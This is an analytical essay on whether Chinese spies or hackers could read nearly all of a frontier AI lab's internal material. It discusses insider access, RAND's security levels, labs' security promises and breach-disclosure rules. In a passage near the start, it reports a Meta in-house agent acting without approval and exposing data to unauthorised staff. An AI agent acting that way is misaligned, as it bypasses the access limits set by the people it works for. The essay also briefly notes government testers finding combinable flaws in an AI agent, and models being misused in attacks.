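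OpenAI sells a similar assistant to other companies. It can combine information from several Slack channels and documents to answer a question, but only from those its user already has permission to open, according to OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT*. In principle, then, an agent doesn't widen anyone's access, but it makes broad access much easier to exploit. OpenAI gives the example of a database query more than 180 lines long, which even its own staff find hard to get right. An intruder with a stolen login would once have needed days to learn where things were and how to extract them. With an agent, they can ask in plain English for a summary of the last month's training experiments, and will get whatever the account's owner could have found.

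If an employee has linked their ChatGPT account to Slack and to company documents, whoever takes over the account may be able to read those as well as the employee's chats. The security researchers who took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 are not known to have used such a connection.

An agent can also break the rules by mistake. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question. The agent acted without approval, which let employees see company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta confirmed the incident and said no user data had been mishandled, according to Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*. The data stayed within the company, but a spy on the staff could have been among those who gained access.

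Agents also help defenders, because each request can leave a written record of what the person wanted to know. That record is often more revealing than a list of opened files. Prosecutors in the OpenAI bugging case are using the engineer's alleged questions to a workplace tool as evidence against him.

### How many spies would full access take?

The answer depends on how much of a lab's material is open to everyone. Suppose a share *s* is open to all staff and the lab divides the rest equally among *k* closed projects. If *n* spies work on *n* different projects, together they can read

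share of the material = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *n* ÷ *k*

With 20 closed projects, and taking 90% as "nearly everything", the results are:

| Share open to all staff | What one spy can read | Spies needed to read 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 18 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 16 |
| 80% | 81% | 10 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 1 |

No lab has published its real figures, and a count of files overstates what a spy gets from the open part, because a lab will close off its most valuable projects first. But the table shows that the number of spies needed for full access rises quickly, reaching ten once a lab closes just a fifth of its material. Those ten would have to be in different projects, and none could be caught. Each would also have to keep copying new material as it appeared, which would create many more chances of setting off an alert and being caught.

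Claims about what China can take may therefore go out of date. Marc Andreessen wrote in March 2024 that he assumed China was downloading everything nightly. OpenAI had not yet described its access controls, and the reports of tents and closed offices came more than a year later. Labs may have had protections before they announced them, and Anthropic had recommended approval by two people as early as July 2023. Still, a single insider could probably read a larger share of a typical lab's internal material then than now, so Andreessen could be wrong today even if he was right at the time.

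Instead of recruiting many spies, a state could recruit one systems administrator who can read every project's stored files and messages. Hackers could get the same access by stealing that administrator's password, much as the BRICKSTORM hackers did at other companies. Labs can split this access among several people and encrypt the most sensitive files so that server administrators can't read them, but somebody still needs enough access to repair the systems when they fail.

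The tool that OpenAI reportedly uses to trace leaks would be another way in. If the anonymous account is right, it can search the company's documents, Slack messages and email across all the tents. An intruder who secretly gained control of it could read most of what full access would include, apart from the weights and perhaps some of the code.

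## Is lab security strong enough to stop a state?

In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic wrote that its protections do not cover state hackers who exploit newly discovered flaws, or insiders with access to the systems that hold its weights. It said that stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". A company that sells to banks and governments has little reason to exaggerate its weakness, so this is good evidence that a capable state could get in. How much effort that would take depends on the lab and on what the state wants to steal. Labs and their critics mostly discuss this using a scale published in 2024.

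### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts about protecting model weights. Fourteen of them were staff of frontier AI companies, and six were government security specialists. From these interviews RAND drew up five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop:

| Level | Attacker | Size of the operation | Some of what RAND asks for |
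|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor sign-in, access by need |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people for several months, up to $1 million, or one employee with wide access | Approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
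| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million | Output limits built into hardware, integrity tests for staff, four layers |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

RAND uses more cautious wording for higher security levels. It says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers.

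China would not have to treat an AI lab as a top priority to attack it at the SL4 level. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations of that size a year. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so a state could aim several at each of them every year, and even good security may fail eventually if the attempts continue. If each operation has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, then

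chance that at least one of *n* operations succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 10% and five operations a year, the chance is 41% in one year and 79% in three. With *p* at 1%, it is 14% in three years. These values of *p* are invented, and the attempts wouldn't be independent. A lab that catches one intruder will look for others, and the attackers will learn from their mistakes. But the calculation shows why usually stopping intruders isn't nearly enough against a state that keeps trying.

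RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". Except when serving customers, a lab at SL5 would keep its weights on a network with no outside connection, and not even people with approved access could carry large amounts of data out of the room. The lab would have to make its own software and hardware or get them from extremely reliable suppliers. It would also have to accept long interruptions, because engineers could not plug in an outside device to repair a broken system. RAND thought labs would probably need help from the national security agencies to do all this, and that serving customers at SL5 would require equipment nobody had yet developed.

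The experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's highest-priority operation. They also disagreed about outbound data limits, which some considered extremely useful and others ineffective and disruptive. The levels summarise expert judgement, and nobody has tested them by having state hackers attack labs at each level.

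### Where do the labs stand?

The most specific public estimate is from May 2025. In *Security*, Thiergart (2025) judged that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, though a few might have started on SL4 and some were much lower. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which is trying to make SL5 achievable, and had discussed security with the labs. But the estimate was informal, and Thiergart did not publish scores for individual companies.

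Even SL2 protections seem to have been incomplete in places. Thiergart said in the same talk that researchers' own machines, including laptops, sometimes still held weights. RAND's SL2 benchmark forbids this, because a thief who steals or infects a laptop can avoid the protections around the servers.

The SL5 Task Force has since grown from about 40 participants to more than 50. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists lab decision-makers, data-centre operators, chip providers and national security leaders among them. The group's first SL5 standard concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. According to MATS, a research training programme, the group is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs and hopes to have a way to secure real ones by 2028. If the group is still building mock-ups,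 it is very unlikely that any lab has reached SL5.

More recent evidence doesn't suggest that the labs have reached SL4 either. Anthropic's admission came nine months after Thiergart's estimate, and Brianna Rosen's assessment also found OpenAI and Anthropic well short of being able to stop a state. The small security company that took over OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July reached some private code with far fewer resources than RAND assigns to an SL4 attacker. But it did so through a weakness in particular accounts and repositories, which doesn't show that it could have reached the weights.

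AI may also be strengthening the attackers RAND described. RAND measured operations partly by the number of skilled people they needed, but AI agents can now do some of that work. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 research, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that models will increasingly help attackers with few resources, and proposes a national programme to reach SL5. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) identifies hacking by AI as the biggest cause of changes in Anthropic's own August risk report, including its appendix on weight security. Defenders have the same tools, so a lab's security level could rise or fall without any change in its written policy.

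### What do the labs promise?

Anthropic is the most explicit about which attackers it promises to protect against. Its ASL-3 standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, ordinary employees and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. It excludes state programmes that single out Anthropic and about ten other groups with the resources of a state. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", who can get access to systems that process model weights.

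Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 have similar names but cover different attackers. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, and RAND gives a senior member of the research team as an example. Such a person could often request access to the weights, and ASL-3 doesn't cover insiders who can do that. Anthropic therefore promises less protection against insiders than SL3 is meant to provide.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, commits the company to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could fully automate AI research or replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, but it writes that it cannot commit to following this recommendation alone.

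Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because less careful companies would set the pace of development if a careful one stopped. This is a reasonable argument about the danger to the world, since a thief who can't get a powerful model from Anthropic may get a similar one from a competitor. It is less reassuring about Anthropic's own secrets, which weak security would expose whether or not a competitor's were exposed too.

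To defend against stronger attackers, Anthropic plans to fund ambitious research on stopping the best-resourced ones in the world. It also plans to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for threats, such as suspicious behaviour by insiders.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. The September 2025 version recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate that research. Of these levels, only SL4 is meant for targeted attacks by states, so the framework did not call for that protection until a model could automate AI research. Google DeepMind also wrote that these measures would be worth much less if other developers did not adopt them.

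The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists security controls for models with "High" capability, including access management, threat modelling and independent audits. The framework does not use RAND's security levels, and OpenAI does not promise in it to stop any particular class of attacker. OpenAI said it would halt development of "Critical" models, the most dangerous category, until it had defined adequate security. It is easier for an outsider to check whether OpenAI has the listed controls than whether they would stop a Chinese intelligence service.

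No lab promises in these documents that its current models are safe from a state that deliberately targets the lab. But a lab's actual security may be better or worse than its written commitments suggest. Google has decades of experience with state hackers and may be better protected than its framework requires, while a lab with an impressive framework may allow exceptions to it for years.

### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

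The fiercest public argument about a lab's security promise concerns the companies that rent computers to Anthropic. Google, Amazon and Microsoft own machines that run its models, so those machines must hold copies of the weights. The essay mentioned earlier argued that Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its promise to guard against corporate espionage teams, because such a team at a cloud provider could have almost unlimited physical access to the machines with an executive's approval.

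The essay's author thought that ASL-3's exemption for about ten highly capable groups did not apply, because people with access to a machine would not need to invent a new way of hacking it. The author saw only about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. But Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attacker, whether or not an attack was likely.

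Two people at Anthropic replied online. One, who works on security, wrote that the company applied ASL-3 protections to its cloud environments without exception, and later pointed to a policy change. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic had rewritten a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The previous wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

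The other, who works on the policy, said the attack was out of scope because an insider could be anyone with authorised access, including people at a partner company. Security specialists often use the word that way. The critic replied that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. The critic estimated that readers would expect the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, but that the broader meaning would cover 2,000 to 3,000.

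The dispute is about what a few words in the footnote mean. Read literally, access to "systems that process model weights" could include a data-centre manager who is never supposed to see the weights. The Anthropic employee had understood it to mean people authorised to use the weights themselves, and did not think thousands of people at partner companies had that authorisation. On that reading, Anthropic must still be well protected against a manager who only has physical access to the machines. The employee believed that it was, but had not examined all the details. The critic doubted it, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

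A broad definition of insiders makes Anthropic's promise easier to keep, but weaker. Under a narrow definition, Anthropic has to protect the weights from people who own and maintain the hardware. Confidential computing could help, because the chip keeps data encrypted in memory while working on it, so even the machine's owner can't easily read it. RAND includes this among its SL4 measures, but judged in mid-2024 that it was not yet ready for everyday use. Anthropic lists access approval and separation of systems among the controls its partners must have, but it has not published enough about them to settle the question. It repeated the disputed wording in its February 2026 report.

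The outcome of this heated argument makes little difference for Chinese espionage. If China's Ministry of State Security recruited a technician at a cloud provider to steal Claude, the technician would be working for a state that had targeted Anthropic. ASL-3 excludes that attack under either definition, so even if Anthropic has fully met the standard, it doesn't cover a Chinese agent with access to the weights.

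### What about code, documents and messages?

Most of these standards deal with model weights, whereas the claim of full access is mainly about code, messages and documents. RAND's 2024 scale explicitly excludes source code, training data and model design. RAND chose weights partly because they are easier to protect, since most people who use a model never need to copy the weights, while many engineers need to know the design. Anthropic says its wider security programme covers its other intellectual property, but ASL-3 sets no comparable goal for protecting that property.

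RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., July 2026) filled part of this gap by extending the scale to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, wherever they are kept. The team consulted 20 experts, identified 44 ways to steal such knowledge, and defined five "insight security levels", ISL1 to ISL5, for protection against the same five classes of attacker.

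At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it, mostly by informal agreement. At ISL3, the lab formalizes this by labeling documents by sensitivity and dividing research into compartments with lists of approved people. It also bans personal devices and portable drives from AI research. OpenAI's reported "tents" resemble these compartments, but a lab with tents would still fall short of ISL3 if its staff discussed the same projects in open Slack channels.

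A lab would need ISL4 to stop ordinary operations by leading states. Employees would have to report certain relationships and follow strict rules on foreign travel. They would work remotely only from approved places and take compulsory holidays, so that colleagues covering for them might notice anything odd. The lab would separate compartments with encryption, shield rooms against radio signals and plant false information to trace leaks. It would also ban AI coding assistants that run on someone else's computers. ISL5 would add government-style clearances and on-site living quarters, and ban remote work entirely.

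No frontier lab has publicly described anything close to ISL4 for its research as a whole. Thiergart thought the extreme compartmentalisation used in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that the government's clearance process was too slow for them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a lab might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how only at level 2. In that case, a state might fail to steal the model but still read many of the documents explaining how the lab made it.

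The experts were most worried about human sources, including employees who reveal too much at conferences or in casual conversation. They thought even amateurs could exploit leaked passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These weaknesses make particular ideas likely to leak, but each usually exposes only a small part of what a lab knows.

### Who checks?

Most outside checks are audits that a lab commissions itself. Anthropic holds several security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. For SOC 2 Type 2, an auditor tests whether the controls a company chose worked as described over a period of months. ISO 27001 certifies that a company has a proper system for managing security risks. Such audits can reveal neglected updates or former employees whose logins still work, but they don't test whether the company could keep out an intelligence service.

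Anthropic also had outsiders audit its early ASL-3 design, and says they made "important suggestions" for improving it. It pays people who report flaws and hires specialists to simulate attacks. The simulations come closer to measuring real security, but Anthropic has not published their detailed results. It has a good reason, since a list of successful attacks would help the next attacker, but without the results outsiders can't tell how often the testers got in or whether they reached the weights.

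RAND's suggestions indicate what a convincing test would involve. At SL3, an elite outside team would have substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and permission to play the part of a dishonest employee. At SL4, testers with experience of intelligence agencies would repeatedly try to steal the weights. A lab could let a government or an independent reviewer confirm the results without publishing the methods.

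Public safety ratings are weaker evidence about break-ins because they measure how much a company has promised and disclosed, so a lab with excellent but secret defences could score badly. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Its reviewers used public documents and companies' survey answers, and graded many safety practices besides security. The same month, the French non-profit SaferAI scored companies' published plans for managing risk, giving Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%.

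Government testers have concentrated on the models and the products built on them. In 2025, the US government's CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and found two flaws that an attacker could combine to take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within a day. But neither CAISI nor Britain's AISI has published a test of whether an intruder could get into a frontier lab's internal network and take its code or staff messages.

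### From a weak defence to a breach

If a lab cannot stop a state, China would have a good chance of getting into some of its systems with a serious and sustained effort. The lab's security would therefore be a poor reason to dismiss reports of a Chinese intrusion.

But nearly every company has weak security by this standard. RAND judged in 2024 that ordinary products and methods could not protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Banks, chip designers and law firms would also fall short, and China doesn't read the complete internal records of all of them. The labs are more tempting than most of these, so China has probably tried harder to get in. Still, we can't conclude from weak security that an attack took place, only that one would be more likely to succeed.

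RAND's levels also describe how hard it is to steal something once. A lab at SL3 might lose its model weights to a well-planned operation and still notice the months of heavy copying that full access would take. Poor security is therefore much stronger evidence that China could steal an American model than that it reads everything inside the company.

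## What evidence would confirm or refute full access?

Proof of full access would need records from both ends: from the lab, of someone still copying nearly everything, and from a Chinese AI company, of the material arriving. A single discovery will probably cover only one end, and so support a lower rung of the ladder of claims. In rough order of strength, the most useful discoveries would be these:

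| Discovery | Rung it would support | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| A forensic report of intruders in a lab's main systems for months | 4 (the Chinese state has lasting access) | Delivery to a Chinese AI company |
| An indictment naming a Chinese AI company as the recipient | 3 (particular secrets have gone to China) | A continuing supply from most of the lab |
| Leaked Chinese files holding recent lab material | 3 for one batch, 4 for a series of fresh ones, 5 if an AI company was receiving nearly everything | Usually the recipient |
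| A planted false document that resurfaces in China | 3 | How much else the thief took |
| Unpublished project names or methods in Chinese work | 3, but weakly | Proof that the source was theft |

### Records from the lab

A good forensic report would give the date an intruder got in, the systems they entered and the files they copied. If investigators found that the intruder had copied code, messages and documents from almost every team until the week of discovery, and could link the intruder to China, few people would doubt that the Chinese state could read the lab's internal files. But the lab's logs can show only where the files were sent, such as a rented server in Singapore, not who opened them afterwards.

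The Cyber Safety Review Board published much of this detail about Microsoft in 2024. The US government dismissed the Board's members in January 2025. Companies that hire private investigators rarely publish the findings, so even a complete report on an AI lab might never reach the public.

### Records from the recipient

American prosecutors have proved in court that a Chinese company received stolen code. Sinovel, a wind turbine maker, was the largest customer of AMSC, an American company that wrote control software for turbines. In 2011, an AMSC engineer in Austria secretly gave Sinovel the source code in return for a lucrative contract. AMSC's technicians later found a stolen version of the software running in a turbine in China, and Sinovel also installed turbines with the stolen code in Massachusetts. Investigators recovered messages between the engineer and Sinovel's staff, and a jury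 convicted the company in January 2018.

An AI company's products reveal little about whether it copied its training code, because a chatbot's customers never receive that code and the weights that open developers publish don't contain it. Tests of a model's origin can detect copied weights but not copied training methods, so prosecutors would need the company's files or messages, or a witness, to prove such copying.

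An indictment of DeepSeek or Alibaba would describe some of that evidence but would still be an accusation. In Linwei Ding's case, the judge threw out the espionage counts after a jury convicted him on all of them. Most trade-secret indictments also concern a fixed set of files. An indictment would support rung 5 only if it described continuing deliveries from most parts of the lab.

### What leaked Chinese files can show

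In February 2024, someone posted more than 500 internal files from I-Soon, the Shanghai hacking contractor mentioned earlier, on GitHub. The files included contracts, product manuals and years of chat messages, some of them employees' complaints about their pay. They showed which foreign agencies I-Soon had targeted, what it charged and how much data it held, including 95 gigabytes of Indian immigration records and three terabytes of call logs from a South Korean telephone company. In March 2025, the US Justice Department charged eight I-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. It alleged that the company had sold to at least 43 police and intelligence bureaus and charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into.

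A similar leak about a frontier lab might contain the lab's name on a list of targets (rung 1), a sample of its code (rung 3) or a batch of staff messages every month (rung 4). For rung 5, the customer would have to be an AI company or someone supplying one, but I-Soon sold mainly to police and intelligence offices. Contractors exaggerate to win business, so an investigator would want to compare a sample with the lab's real files before believing a sales document.

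No frontier lab is known to be among I-Soon's victims. That is weak evidence that the labs were safe, because I-Soon was a small contractor that mostly pursued governments, telephone companies and dissidents, and many of its leaked files date from before ChatGPT. Chinese intelligence would presumably assign harder targets, such as frontier labs, to a better team.

The most revealing leak would come from the officials who distribute stolen secrets. In the early 1980s, Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who assessed stolen technology, gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents showing what Soviet industry had asked spies to get and what they had delivered. Similar Chinese documents that paired an AI company's requests with recent files from an American lab could confirm full access almost on their own. They could also refute it if they showed that the spies had failed to meet most of the requests.

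### Planted documents and telltale details

France shared Vetrov's papers with the United States. According to Gus Weiss, the American official who proposed the plan, the CIA then used them to slip flawed designs to Soviet spies. A frontier lab could plant something less harmful, such as a memo about a made-up experiment, method and result. If the method's name later turned up in a Chinese company's notes, the lab would know someone had read the memo. It could also give each team a slightly different version to find out which team's copy had leaked.

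The lyrics website Genius tried this on Google. It mixed straight and curly apostrophes in a pattern that spelled "red handed" in Morse code, and in 2019 it reported finding more than 100 examples of copied lyrics in Google's search results. Google replied that it licensed lyrics from other companies. The pattern was good evidence that the lyrics had been copied, but it didn't show who had copied them. A false memo that surfaced at Alibaba might also have come through a former employee or another American lab.

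If one planted memo turned up in China, that would establish rung 3 for that memo. If a lab planted twenty in unrelated projects and most turned up there within weeks, the evidence would be much stronger and could support the top rung. If none turned up, the lab would learn little, because a Chinese company might test a memo's invented method, find that it failed and never mention it.

Unpublished names are weaker evidence, because people gossip and change jobs. OpenAI's code name Strawberry was in the press two months before the company released o1, so a Chinese engineer could have learned it from the news. Matching details are harder to explain. If a Chinese training program used the same six arbitrary settings as an American lab's private one, and each setting had ten plausible values, the chance of a coincidence would be one in a million if engineers picked values at random. The real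 chance would be higher, because engineers favour the same round numbers. A researcher who moved from one company to the other could also have brought the settings along.

### What would count against full access?

No lab can prove that it has never had a spy on its staff or an intruder in its network. A search of every computer may still miss something, and a spy who memorizes documents instead of copying them leaves nothing to find. Full access is easier to refute than spying in general, because the claim is false if Chinese companies lack some large, current part of what the lab has, even if many other secrets have leaked.

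An independent team could search a lab's network, including old backups and the kinds of neglected devices where Chinese hackers have stayed hidden for more than a year at other companies. The team should check which files each account opened as well as how much data left, because even a year of staff messages would hardly stand out in the traffic of a company that serves millions of customers, while one account opening every project's documents would. If several such searches a few months apart found nothing, that would be good evidence against a large, continuing intrusion, but weaker evidence against a group of insiders who each read only their own projects. The searches also wouldn't rule out an intrusion at any supplier or cloud provider that the team hadn't searched.

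Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations to governments published in June, proposes requiring developers to run regular test attacks on their own defences and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they find. The tests would cover algorithmic secrets and dishonest insiders as well as weights, and government agencies might eventually run some of them. These tests would show whether someone could get in, but the agency would need a search to learn whether someone already has.

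Internal documents from a Chinese AI company could provide stronger evidence. They might show its engineers guessing how Anthropic had trained Claude, or spending weeks of scarce computing on an approach Anthropic had already tried and dropped. If so, those engineers couldn't read Anthropic's research notes. One such document would not be decisive, since the company might tell only a few people where its ideas came from. A year of planning papers and messages among its senior researchers showing the same pattern would be strong evidence against full access.

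### Who has to disclose a theft?

Nobody has publicly reported a discovery that would confirm full access. How strongly this counts against full access depends partly on whether a lab that found a theft would have to tell anyone.

A company with shares listed in the United States must publicly report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but the Justice Department can postpone publication, as it did for F5. The rule covers any information on the company's systems, including code, messages and model weights.

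But a theft can be very useful to China without being material to the shareholders of a huge company. Google discovered the extent of Ding's copying within weeks of the rule taking effect in December 2023. The public learned of it from his indictment the following March, not from a securities filing. The rule also doesn't apply to private companies. And an employee who memorizes documents he is allowed to read may not have caused a cybersecurity incident.

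California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025 according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to private developers too. It requires them to report "critical safety incidents", but theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from shortly before the law passed. A developer therefore need not report a spy who copies its weights without hurting anyone. The list of incidents does not include theft of code or staff messages. Legislators had amended the bill to limit some kinds of incident to those that cause harm.

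Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. State officials may share a report with the governor, the legislature or the federal government, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The public can't obtain the report through a records request. From January 2027, the office must give the governor and legislature an anonymized yearly summary, so even a reported theft might appear there only as part of a total.

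In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. They can meet this duty by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes is voluntary. Signatories must tell the EU's AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The removal of model weights counts as such a breach, whether or not anyone gets hurt. It is less clear whether a developer would have to report stolen code or messages.

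The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). To make companies less afraid of reporting, it has stated that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this may not hold in practice, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

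| Rule | Stolen weights | Stolen code or messages | Who hears, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rules, for listed companies | If material to investors | If material to investors | The public, four business days after the company decides the theft is material |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the theft leads to death or injury | Not covered | A state office, within 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Covered | Unclear | The EU's AI Office, within five days |
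| Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 (not law) | Covered | Not covered | A government agency, within 15 days |

A private lab that caught China reading its code and messages could therefore, in most circumstances, lawfully decline to tell the American public. It might have to disclose the theft if the thieves had also taken personal data, which other laws protect. Anthropic's proposal would close the gap in California's rule on weights by requiring developers to report any theft of a covered model's weights, but it would not close the gap for code and messages.

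### What Anthropic told its investors

On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent the US securities regulator a draft of its share prospectus, which describes the company to potential investors. The prospectus became public on 26 October. Risks take up about 94 of its roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

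A company can be sued over false statements and omissions in a prospectus, and it can also be penalized for describing something there as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2024, the technology company Unisys paid a $4 million penalty for presenting hacking as a hypothetical risk when it knew that intruders had broken in twice and taken gigabytes of data.

Constantin quotes Anthropic as writing of applicants with false identities, "We have been and expect that we will continue to be targeted", so this has already happened. Constantin describes pressure on staff from state-backed actors and competitors only as something that could happen. Neither warning shows whether a spy has got a job at the company. Anthropic's figures would not include a false applicant it failed to catch, and an employee recruited by a state or competitor would be unlikely to report it.

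The best-known admissions of past failures concern matters other than access to internal systems. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), but those safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing its models, not to keep intruders out of its network. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) lists what the company disclosed about China. Outsiders have tried to copy its models and have got around its export controls, and a Chinese state-backed group used Claude Code in attacks on about 30 organisations in 2025. Anthropic also described its weights as valuable targets for state espionage. The list includes no successful Chinese theft of Anthropic's weights, code or messages.

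This is some evidence that Anthropic didn't know of a huge theft when it filed, because selling shares without disclosing that China was reading all its files would be an enormous legal risk. But Anthropic could disclose only what it had found, so the prospectus doesn't rule out a theft it hadn't detected. The prospectus also covers only Anthropic, so it provides no evidence about OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

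### Would Chinese engineers keep quiet?

The silence of Chinese engineers may be worth more than the silence of American labs. If Chinese AI companies had full access, many of their staff would be working with the stolen material. Suppose 200 people know where it comes from, and each has an independent chance *q* per year of telling someone who makes it public. The chance that the secret is still safe after three years is

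chance of silence = (1 − *q*)^600

The chance of silence is 55% if *q* is one in a thousand and about 0.2% if it is one in a hundred. Nobody knows the right value. It could be low, because an engineer who talked would risk prison in China and the company could tell most of its staff that the ideas came from a colleague. But engineers also emigrate, move to competitors and fall out with their employers. The I-Soon files became public even though the company's main customers were the police and intelligence services.

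### A worked estimate

A likelihood ratio is a way to express how much an observation should change someone's mind. It is the probability of the observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio below 1 counts against the claim, and a ratio near 1 makes little difference either way. To use it, a person turns the starting probability into odds (10% is odds of 1 to 9) and multiplies:

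new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Take someone who gives full access a 10% chance before considering two observations. The first is that Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation. Suppose the probability of that is 0.3 if they have full access and 0.9 if they don't, which gives a ratio of one third. The second is that nobody has published proof. Suppose the probability of that is 0.6 if the claim is true and 1 if it is false, for a ratio of 0.6. Then

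new odds = 1/9 × 1/3 × 0.6 ≈ 0.022

which is a probability of about 2%. The result depends heavily on the starting point:

| Starting probability of full access | After both observations |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 64% |

All the inputs are invented. The 0.3 is the easiest to dispute, because a company with everything but the weights would still want the model's answers. If it were 0.7 instead, the person who started at 10% would finish at 5%, and the one who started at 50% would finish at 32%.

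Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that the observations are independent once we know whether the claim is true, and they may not be. A careful intelligence service might tell the companies to keep distilling as a cover story, and the same service would be good at preventing leaks. If the probability of silence given both full access and continued distillation is, say, 0.8 instead of 0.6, the results rise to about 3% and 21%. Someone who starts at 10% partly because Chinese companies distil, and then applies the ratio for distillation, also counts the same evidence twice.

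The calculation leaves out evidence for full access, such as the labs' weak security, but that evidence has little effect. Security this weak is common, so its probability might be 1 with full access and 0.9 without it, a ratio of only 1.1. Finding a planted memo on a Chinese AI company's server would matter far more. Suppose the probability of finding one is 0.5 if the company has full access and 0.02 if it doesn't, allowing for a smaller theft that happened to include the memo. The ratio would be 25, and the two pieces of evidence together would raise the person's estimate from 2% to about 36%.
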